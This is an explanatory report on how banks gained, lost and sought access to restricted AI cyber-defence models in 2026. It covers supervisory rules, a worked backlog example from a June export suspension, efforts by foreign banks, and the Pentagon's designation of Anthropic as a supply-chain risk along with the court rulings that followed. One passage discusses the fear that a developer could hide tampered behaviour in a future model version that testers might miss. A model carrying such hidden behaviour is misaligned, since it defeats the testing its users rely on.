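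For each flaw, the bank needs to know whether an outsider can reach it, what the outsider would control afterwards, and whether the attack worked in the isolated copy. It should also check whether the flaw is already public. The OCC reports that attackers keep exploiting publicly known flaws in banks and their suppliers, and that its examiners have raised concerns about late patches and software that its makers no longer support.

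The bank can fix flaws in its own code. When a flaw is in a supplier's product, the bank has to report it privately, then limit the damage while it waits for a fix, for example by switching off the affected feature or blocking outside connections to it. The bank reports flaws in open-source components to the volunteers who maintain them.

Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse, is meant to spare those volunteers duplicate reports. But when it began in July, it was unclear how companies would join or how it would protect sensitive reports, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The publication thinks bank regulators may eventually treat using the clearinghouse's information as good practice.

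A long list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous to keep, since anyone who stole it could use it to plan an attack. A bank can reduce this risk by scanning its most exposed systems first and repairing them before scanning the rest. Continuing to scan is still worthwhile, because an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws.

### Reporting to supervisors

Under the federal incident rule, a bank must notify its main regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious computer-security incident has occurred. Finding a flaw in an isolated test does not normally start this deadline if nobody has used the flaw. If the bank's logs show that somebody has, the flaw may be part of an incident, but the 36 hours start only when the bank determines that the incident is serious enough.

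Service providers have a separate duty to tell affected banks as soon as possible about a security incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, covered services for four hours or more. This duty probably wouldn't have helped banks in June. A government order to withdraw a model isn't a security incident in the ordinary sense, and an AI developer may not count as a bank service provider under the rule. A bank that wants notice of a suspension should require it in the contract.

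Examiners may still ask for the test results during an ordinary examination. On 16 July 2026 the three federal bank regulators explained how they would handle "highly sensitive" material, which bank management identifies. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives network diagrams and detailed penetration-test results as examples, and a list of flaws found by Mythos would seem to qualify too. Examiners can read such material at the bank instead of moving it to their own systems, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026).

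Banks have reason to ask for this. eWeek reported that the Federal Reserve Board's inspector general rated the Board's information-security programme "not effective" in 2025, and that one of its weaknesses was how it classified confidential supervisory information. The Board says that it is reorganising the programme and that later outside assessments found mainly governance problems rather than technical ones.

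### The rules on suppliers and models

The regulators issued their current guidance on outside suppliers in 2023. It covers everything from choosing a supplier to ending the contract. The regulators expect banks to take more care with suppliers that support critical work. A bank that uses Mythos through a cloud company should therefore assess both the cloud company and the model's developer.

On 11 September 2026, the regulators proposed replacing this text with a shorter, less prescriptive version, under which banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal is non-binding, and its comment period has been extended to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party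 Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stands until the regulators finish the new version. The Federal Reserve is also consulting on a separate guide for the community banks it supervises.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the guidance on model risk, meaning the harm a bank can suffer from a wrong or misused model, that had applied since 2011. Bowman explained that the new text doesn't apply to generative AI or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. A bank can therefore use Mythos without the formal validation it would give a loan-pricing model. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds that the guidance matters most for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

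The regulators' guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but they said they would ask for information about both, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026). An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the regulators left these systems out because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern them. That seems right, because binding information security standards still require a bank to protect customer data, whichever tool it uses. In February, the Treasury also worked with the industry on shared AI terminology and risk practices for financial companies, which banks can use but don't have to follow.

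Critics think supervisors have given up too much leverage. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank formally, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Bowman defends the policies by arguing that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks, the kind that cause banks to fail. But an unfixed software flaw costs a bank nothing until someone exploits it, so an examiner may find it hard to show that a slow repair is a material risk while there is still time to prevent the loss.

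### A worked example from the June suspension

Suppose a bank requires Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to review every software change, and an engineer to check the result, before the change goes live. The export order stopped both models from the evening of Friday 12 June 2026 until 30 June, a period of 11 working days, excluding the public holiday on 19 June.

The bank had several fallbacks. If it already had a contract with Anthropic, the quickest replacement would have been Claude Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover, but a wider order against the company could have stopped that too. Such an order wouldn't have affected OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model. Nobody else can switch off an open-weight model running on the bank's own computers, but it needs suitable hardware, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which some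 banks won't accept.

The size of the backlog depends on a few invented numbers:

- Programmers submit 300 changes each working day.
- With its usual model the bank can review 360 a day, so it has 60 to spare.
- Without any model, engineers can review 40 a day by hand.
- A fallback model lets the bank review another 210 a day, making 250.

The backlog is the number of working days the suspension lasts multiplied by the daily shortfall. With no fallback, it is 11 × (300 − 40), or 2,860 changes. Once the bank regains access to the model, it clears 60 of these a day on top of its normal work, so clearing them all takes 48 working days. A suspension that ended on 30 June would delay software until early September.

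| Situation | Backlog when the usual model returns | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 2,860 | 48 |
| No fallback, but Mythos 5 returns on Monday 29 June | 2,340 | 39 |
| Fallback starts after six working days of approvals and tests | 1,810 | 31 |
| Fallback ready on the first day | 550 | 10 |

The second row applies to a bank on the government's list for the partial return of Mythos 5, which *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported on Friday 26 June. Being on that list would have saved the bank nine working days of catching up, compared with 38 if it had had a fallback ready.

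The weaker fallback model may miss flaws, so the bank should have its usual model recheck the riskiest changes. Rechecking 10% of the 2,310 changes the fallback reviewed would add 231 reviews and lengthen the catch-up from 10 working days to 14.

The order of the work matters as much as the total. Suppose 30 of each day's 300 changes are urgent because they fix a security flaw or affect payments. If engineers review 40 changes a day at random, they cover about four urgent ones, and 286 urgent changes are waiting by the end of the suspension. If they review the urgent ones first, none are waiting, even without a fallback. The bank would still have 2,860 changes in the queue, but it could delay most of them without much harm.

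### Contract terms and drills

No contract can require a provider to break an export order, so the useful terms are those the provider can honour while the model is unavailable:

- The provider approves the bank in advance for a named fallback model, with the same permissions for security work. Otherwise the fallback may refuse requests that the suspended model accepted.
- The bank can export its instructions, logs and past findings at any time, and keeps its own copy.
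- Fees stop during a suspension, and the bank can leave without penalty if it lasts longer than an agreed period.
- The provider offers extra capacity afterwards. In the example, raising the spare capacity from 60 reviews a day to 180 would cut the recovery from 48 working days to 16, if the bank had enough engineers to check the results.
- The provider gives notice of a suspension as soon as the law allows.

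Advance notice would have helped little in June, when Anthropic itself had only hours' warning. A small bank may also be unable to get the other terms, because an AI developer with more applicants than places has little reason to negotiate. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), bank trade groups pointed to suppliers' growing market power.

The bank can take the remaining steps without the provider's agreement. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues advise companies to know which models their products depend on and to build systems that can switch to another. They also advise against product plans that assume a new model will be available on its first day. A bank would be making such a plan if it promised a launch date for a payment service whose code only one model can review.

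Switching to the fallback model may fail when the bank needs it if nobody has tried it before. Twice a year, the bank could turn off its main model for a working day and count how many changes the team reviews with the fallback. It should also keep a set of, say, 100 flaws that it has already repaired, and test how many each model finds in the old code. If the main model finds 80 and the fallback 60, the bank can see which kinds of flaw the fallback misses and assign engineers to look for those.

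A bank should run the same test when a suspended model comes back. Fable 5 returned in July with added safeguards that pass some requests to Opus 4.8 (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*). A bank that resumed its reviews without checking could have been getting some answers from the weaker model.

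## How banks outside the United States get access

Several large American banks were testing Mythos Preview within about a week of the Treasury meeting on 7 April 2026. Banks elsewhere wanted it too. Anthropic planned to give it to some of them, but the US government objected. A foreign bank's chances of getting access then depended as much on its government's dealings with American officials as on its own security.

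### The extension that stalled in April

Anthropic was optimistic at first about giving British banks access to Mythos quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, published on 16 April 2026, quoted Pip White, the company's head for northern Europe, promising British financial institutions access "in the next week". The Financial Times' *UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks* reported that British officials were discussing a wider rollout with the company. Cyprus Mail then cited sources who expected banks in the rest of Europe to get the model within days or weeks, once Anthropic had checked that the rollout would be secure.

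Anthropic met neither timetable. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that the White House spent several weeks blocking a proposal to add about 70 organisations. Officials feared somebody would misuse a model that can write exploits, and they thought the secure facilities, access controls and monitoring needed for a larger group did not exist yet. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* also reports that the government intervened on national security grounds after European banks had spent weeks seeking access.

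No export order covered Mythos Preview, so the objection seems to have had no legal force. Anthropic still had reason to respect it, because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court and needed the government's goodwill for later releases.

### Japan

On 12 May, officials from Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo to request access to Mythos. The American side signalled that it would consider the request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The Japanese government was also asking for access.

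A day later, a person with direct knowledge expected the banks to get access in about two weeks (Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026)). Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama then publicly gave the same timetable, according to Japan Today's *Japan's Megabanks Get Anthropic's Claude Mythos After US Treasury Brokers Sovereign Access*. FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model* reports that the banks still had to pass security vetting and sign agreements with Anthropic before connecting the model to their working systems.

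Katayama also announced a working group on the risks. Its members, about three dozen in all, included the three banks, the Bank of Japan, the financial regulator and Anthropic's Japanese arm. Such a group is useful even if only a few members have the model, because those members can warn the others about flaws in software they all use.

On 2 June, Katayama said the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among the roughly 150 organisations Anthropic was adding to Project Glasswing (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). The institutions probably include the three banks, although neither Jiji Press nor Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) names them. The government counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, but it did not disclose whether companies in any industry besides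 finance had access. Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, urged the government to find a way to cover the other industries too.

Japanese organisations got access three weeks after the meeting with Bessent, the quickest documented success for banks outside the United States. Bessent's support probably helped. But Anthropic admitted organisations from more than a dozen other countries on the same day, so the meeting may have had more effect on which Japanese organisations got access than on when they got it.

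### The euro area

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was the first euro-area authority to press publicly for access. Its president, Joachim Nagel, wanted all institutions to have the model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. it-daily's *Banks worried* quotes his colleague Michael Theurer as wanting the European Commission and national governments to approach "the company — or rather the United States" about access.

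The Commission first approached Anthropic, which met its representatives and briefed them on the model's abilities and risks, as Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis confirmed in Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow*. The Commission was reportedly looking for a way to let European banks test their defences with the model. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May but reached no agreement with anyone able to solve it. Later that month, Spanish officials publicly called the Commission's talks with Anthropic deadlocked, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

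Anthropic's expansion on 2 June included euro-area organisations. A source gave the Financial Times a list of countries that includes Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. No public report identifies a bank from any of these six countries. Anthropic described most of the newcomers as suppliers of critical infrastructure and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By number of people affected, a company whose software runs in hundreds of banks ranks above nearly any single bank.

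The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, told them to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks without waiting for access to the models. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, said in an interview reported on 13 May (Aaj News, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). The ECB summoned banks to a meeting on the subject in late May. On 7 July, it wrote to their chief executives to demand an action plan by 31 October (Buch, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

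Buch's letter asks for a plan with named people, money and deadlines. In the short term, banks should:

- list their technology, including suppliers' software and open-source components, and repair whatever faces the internet first;
- prepare to install more patches, more often, and make sure that suppliers' contracts allow for this;
- watch logs and network traffic more closely for signs of a break-in;
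- check that suppliers are ready for flaws to become public faster.

Over the longer term, banks should replace outdated systems and divide their networks so that an intruder who gets past the outer defences can't reach every part. They should also practise responding to attacks that come faster and in greater numbers than before. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider changes to inspections case by case, much as American supervisors had paused some examinations in the spring.

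A bank can do almost everything in the letter without Mythos. Buch says AI tools could complement vulnerability scanning "where appropriate", after the bank has assessed their risks. The letter is based on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks to manage technology risk. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) points out that DORA doesn't guarantee a bank any particular tool for this. A euro-area bank is therefore fully accountable for flaws that an attacker might find with a model the bank can't get. When the letter went out, euro-area banks still lacked the restricted versions, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

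### The United Kingdom

Unlike British banks, British officials had early access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had assessed Mythos Preview by mid-April. In a letter of 15 April, quoted by Starling Insights, the government told Anthropic that the institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before.

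The institute's work could not replace access for the banks. Testers can measure how well a model attacks a sample network, but finding the flaws in a bank's payment software requires running the model on that software, and the banks keep most of that code private.

In late May, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks still couldn't use Mythos even for a trial. Traders Union's *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access* reports that he thought politics within the US administration was holding up the process, although Anthropic seemed willing. The Next Web's article on BNP Paribas instead reports that Anthropic itself resisted wider access in Europe because the model would become a weapon. Bailey's account fits the other evidence better, since Anthropic had announced a date for British banks in April. But both accounts could be partly right if Anthropic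 wanted to extend access slightly but feared extending it widely.

OpenAI took advantage of the delay. In early June it gave nine major British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*. NatWest and Santander already had it under existing agreements. Anthropic replied that Mythos was more capable than GPT-5.5 and needed more careful handling. However, the AI Security Institute, which had tested both models, told Cyber Daily that they reached "a similar level of performance" on its benchmarks.

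Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government adviser on AI in banking, said that very few banks in Britain had Mythos by mid-July, and that most of those were the local operations of American lenders (Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The chief executive of one of the country's largest banks said that the big British lenders had no date for access. Some American banks in London could therefore use Mythos to find flaws, while the big British banks could not.

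### Other authorities and countries

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies. It sought information about Mythos rather than access to it. Payment Expert reports that Anthropic agreed to meet Bailey and outline the threats the model could pose to financial institutions. The publication also expected the FSB to receive findings from the organisations already testing the model.

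Briefings of this kind can reach countries that nobody would choose for early access. If testers keep finding the same mistake in how programs check payment messages, the FSB can tell its members to look for it. But a bank in Madrid can't learn from a briefing which line of its own code contains the mistake.

Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, warned in April that giving Swiss banks immediate, broad access to the model would itself create a systemic risk, The Next Web reported, because the results could overwhelm the teams that respond to security incidents. On 29 April, Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, told technology and risk chiefs at banks and insurers by email that models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos" greatly shorten the time available to deal with a risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, notes that regulators don't usually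 name products. The email became public only in July, through an access-to-information request, with parts blacked out.

The two warnings are compatible. If a bank learns of 500 flaws in a week but can repair only 50, its staff are overwhelmed, as FINMA feared, and they have less time than before to repair the rest, as OSFI said. Both problems are reasons for a bank to add repair staff before it asks for a stronger model.

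The Financial Times listed Switzerland, Canada, Australia, India and South Korea among the countries in the June expansion, but no public report names a bank from these countries as part of it. Canadian banks did get access to OpenAI's model, according to Cyber Daily. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, and Indian authorities were monitoring the issue in the spring.

Singapore and the United Kingdom are not on the list. However, the list names only 14 countries, while Anthropic spoke of more than 15, so it is incomplete. Singapore's cybersecurity agency has published advice on frontier models, but there is no public record of a Singaporean bank getting access to Mythos.

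### What the June order changed

The export order came ten days after Anthropic announced its expansion. It covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had been promising to foreign partners. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 June that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, still had the preview. But the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

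Under the order's wording, a Japanese bank already using the preview could therefore have continued. No Japanese bank seems to have disclosed whether it did. Some may not have started using it, because Anthropic required each new partner to meet its security requirements before getting access, and ten days is a short time for a large bank to do that.

The order did more harm to organisations that were still waiting for access. On 26 June, Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return only to "certain US organisations" (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). The exemption for those organisations' foreign employees helped a French engineer at an approved American bank, but not a French bank.

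Anthropic kept coordinating foreign access with the government after Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. An Anthropic spokesperson told Seers that by 14 July the company had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, but did not name any. ENISA got Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the first partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the agency was testing it after the EU had held negotiations.

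ENISA's access doesn't extend to euro-area banks. The agency can learn what the model does and improve its advice, as the British institute could in April, but it doesn't own the banks' code.

### The position in late 2026

A foreign bank can now seek access in a more ordinary way, by applying to Anthropic's and OpenAI's verified cyber programmes or Google's Fairwind, provided the company running the programme sells its models in the bank's country.

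US officials still take part in the review for Anthropic's top tier of access, which covers attacks on critical systems such as interbank transfers. A London bank might be able to confirm flaws in its website with Anthropic's permission alone but need the US government's cooperation to test whether an intruder could reach the payment network. British regulators may not be able to help the bank much, since the review is between Anthropic and the US government.

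No big British or euro-area bank appears to have announced that it has Mythos 5 or a successor. This is only weak evidence that they are still waiting, because banks say little about their security tools. The July reports are the latest clear public account of what those banks lacked.

### Whether to share with allies

Supporters of sharing argue that banks depend on each other across borders. Suppose an attack stops a large bank in Milan from sending payments for a day. A bank in New York expecting €2 billion from it has to find the money elsewhere and may delay its own payments, even if its own software is secure. Bailey said in a speech on 14 July that "no country can seal itself off" from systems that cross borders.

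Banks also use many of the same programs. If the Milan bank found a flaw in a widely used database and reported it, the supplier's repair would protect the New York bank too. This benefit is smaller when the supplier already has the model, as many of Anthropic's partners do. But suppliers don't see how each bank has configured and connected their products.

However, every additional user gives attackers another way to reach the model. If each organisation has a 0.5% yearly chance of misuse, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one case in a year among the 50 or so organisations that had Mythos Preview in April would be 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. Adding the 70 organisations that the White House blocked would have raised it to 45%.

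These figures leave out the breaches that access would prevent, so they don't settle whether to share it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that access cuts a foreign bank's yearly chance of a breach that spreads abroad from 2% to 1%. For every 200 such banks, sharing would prevent two breaches a year and cause one case of misuse. Sharing would be worthwhile unless the misuse did more than twice as much damage as a breach. The benefit is probably greater for a large bank that clears payments for others, and may be close to nothing for a small lender with few connections.

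The damage from misuse also depends on how quickly the provider notices an intruder and cuts off access, so monitoring matters at least as much as how many organisations are on the list. The one publicly known leak of Mythos Preview came through a contractor's systems and began on launch day, when JPMorganChase was the only bank among the announced partners. Keeping foreign banks out was therefore not enough to contain the model, though one incident can't show that those banks are safe.

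Some bankers accepted the restriction. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone was trying to get access but that he thought limiting it was right for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. This was sensible while Mythos seemed far ahead of any rival and most of the flaws it had found had not been fixed.

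Keeping Mythos from banks outside the United States became harder to defend within weeks. By early June, OpenAI was supplying British, European, Canadian and Japanese banks with a model that performed about as well as Mythos in the British institute's tests. Withholding Mythos from those banks could reduce the risk only to the extent that it was better than OpenAI's model. Bailey said the different treatment of the two companies was hard to explain, and US officials don't seem to have explained it publicly.

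Refusing access also has a diplomatic downside. Rees responded to the British banks' exclusion by calling for domestic AI models and closer relations with AI companies outside the United States, including in China. American officials who restrict access to keep technology from China should count it as a loss if a British bank turns to a Chinese supplier.

The case for admitting large, well-supervised banks in allied countries seems stronger than the case against, at least since the middle of 2026. FINMA's concern justifies admitting them in stages and asking each one how many flaws it can repair in a month. Nationality alone is a poor reason to refuse a bank, particularly when an American bank's London office already has the model.

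### Results by country

| Country or body | Route | Date in 2026 | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Banks and government ask the US Treasury Secretary | 12 May to 2 June | Access for the government and several financial institutions |
| Euro-area banks | Anthropic's planned extension; Commission talks | April to July | No bank publicly known to have Mythos |
| ENISA (EU) | Commission talks | 10 September | Mythos 5, for testing |
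| UK AI Security Institute | Government testing | By 15 April | Tested Mythos Preview |
| UK banks | Anthropic's promise; Bank of England appeals | April to July | A very small number, mainly arms of American banks; nine large banks got GPT-5.5-Cyber in early June |
| Financial Stability Board | Agreement with Anthropic | Spring | Briefings, not the model |
| Switzerland | Glasswing expansion | 2 June | Some organisations; no bank named |
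| Canada | Glasswing expansion; OpenAI | Spring to June | Some organisations got Mythos; banks got OpenAI's model |
| Australia, India, South Korea | Glasswing expansion | 2 June | Some organisations; no bank named |
| Singapore | None public | None | No documented access |

### What a refused bank can do

The quickest substitute is usually another American developer's model. In the spring, OpenAI's cyber programme required phishing-resistant log-ins, which most large banks can provide. OpenAI's safeguards still blocked approved users from work such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

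A second American model is a weaker fallback for a foreign bank than for an American one. Both banks can switch if the US government restricts one company's model. But if it bars foreign persons from every covered frontier model, the American bank keeps access for at least its employees who are US citizens or permanent residents, while the foreign bank loses all of the models at once. A bank in Frankfurt therefore needs at least one fallback that doesn't depend on an American provider.

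Banks outside the United States could use a European model. BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank, is among several institutions helping the French developer Mistral build a cyber model as a counterpart to Mythos. When The Next Web described the project in May, nobody had independently demonstrated what the model could do. BNP Paribas already had a three-year agreement to use Mistral's other models, so joining the project probably required little extra commitment. A smaller bank might do better to wait for test results.

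The bank could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, which keeps its code in-house and out of reach of a foreign government's order. The drawbacks are the same as for an American bank, including that many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A model running on machines with no outside connection cannot send data to its developer, but the bank still has to check any repair the model writes before using it.

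A bank that is refused access can still have other organisations do some of the work. It can ask its software suppliers whether they have scanned their products with a restricted model, starting with internet-facing products. It can also hire a security firm that has access and receive the firm's reviewed findings. Hiring a firm may be nearly as good as having access if the bank needs one thorough test of its payment software, but it is less suitable for checking hundreds of software changes a day.

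If the bank can afford only one of these, it can compare them using the test suggested earlier for fallback models, which checks how many of the bank's already repaired flaws each one finds. If an open-weight model finds 55 out of 100 and the best hosted model the bank can get finds 60, the bank loses little by choosing the open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. If the open-weight model finds only 20, the bank needs the hosted model or an outside firm, and should keep applying for better access.

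## Orders that forbid organisations to use a model

A government can also order organisations not to use a model that its maker is willing to supply. Such an order binds the customer, so it can cover models whose makers are outside the government's jurisdiction, including Chinese models. The largest case so far, though, involves an American company, Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk in March 2026, three months before the Commerce Department restricted its exports.

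### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the military asked the model.

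In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was written without AI in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said no supplier would have a veto over the military. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

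On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to military systems or as essential to them. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March.

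### Two statutes with different definitions

Each letter relied on a different statute. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones the department considered.

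The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which includes section 4713 of title 41. Its definition is broader because it refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, not only an adversary. FASCSA can apply across the government, but Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) explains that the designation of Anthropic covers only Pentagon contracts.

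Neither designation stops a contractor from using Claude in its other business. Government lawyers conceded in the California case that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban on commercial activity. Suppose a bank issues travel cards to soldiers under a Pentagon contract. Hegseth's post would have required the bank to stop using Claude everywhere, including in its branches, whereas FASCSA requires it to check for Claude only in its work on the card contract.

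### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, made the written case for the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the one in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

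Little evidence supported the fear of a sudden shutdown. Anthropic can switch off its commercial service, as it did in June, but it gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model already deployed on military systems. Government lawyers later said their real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. That is a more serious worry, since testers could miss behaviour that a developer had hidden in a model. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Other AI developers could tamper with their models in the same way, but Anthropic had lost officials' trust.

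### Which agencies and contractors had to act

Eight civilian agencies ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most within hours of the President's post. They included the Treasury and the State, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Five others, including Commerce and NASA, took steps that the judge considered too preliminary to count as final decisions. A court blocked the President's directive on 26 March, and by mid-April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Mythos.

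On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products. The period would have ended on 2 September. Her memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify compliance by the end of the 180 days, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Davies also allowed for exemptions beyond the deadline.

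Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a nearly identical memo dated 2 April moved the deadline to 29 September. The memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", perhaps because the court had blocked one of the designations a week earlier.

Some contractors got much less than 180 days. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic by 1 August and remove it by 1 September, which left 54 days for a company that first heard of the ban from this memo. Smaller suppliers often heard from their customers instead of the government. The defence manufacturer General Atomics, for example, told its suppliers in *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) to read the Pentagon memo, review their orders and take any steps needed to comply.

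The ban also affected companies with no military work. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what it meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the section 3252 designation and both social media directives on 26 March. But on 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The judges described the potential harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's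 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed this against the danger of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term doesn't fit the definition. Hegseth had written that no milder measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

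The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions indefinitely. The majority considered the lack of advance notice harmless because Anthropic had since argued its case to the Pentagon and lost. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

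Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the statute alongside words such as "sabotage" and should likewise require deception. Otherwise, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They disagree mainly about motive, and there is evidence for both views. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports the majority's view. But Amodei had already criticised military uses of AI in January, and Michael's memo repeatedly cites Anthropic's public statements as a reason for distrust. Probably the refusal triggered the ban and the criticism made it harsher,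 particularly in the order to contractors that no statute supported.

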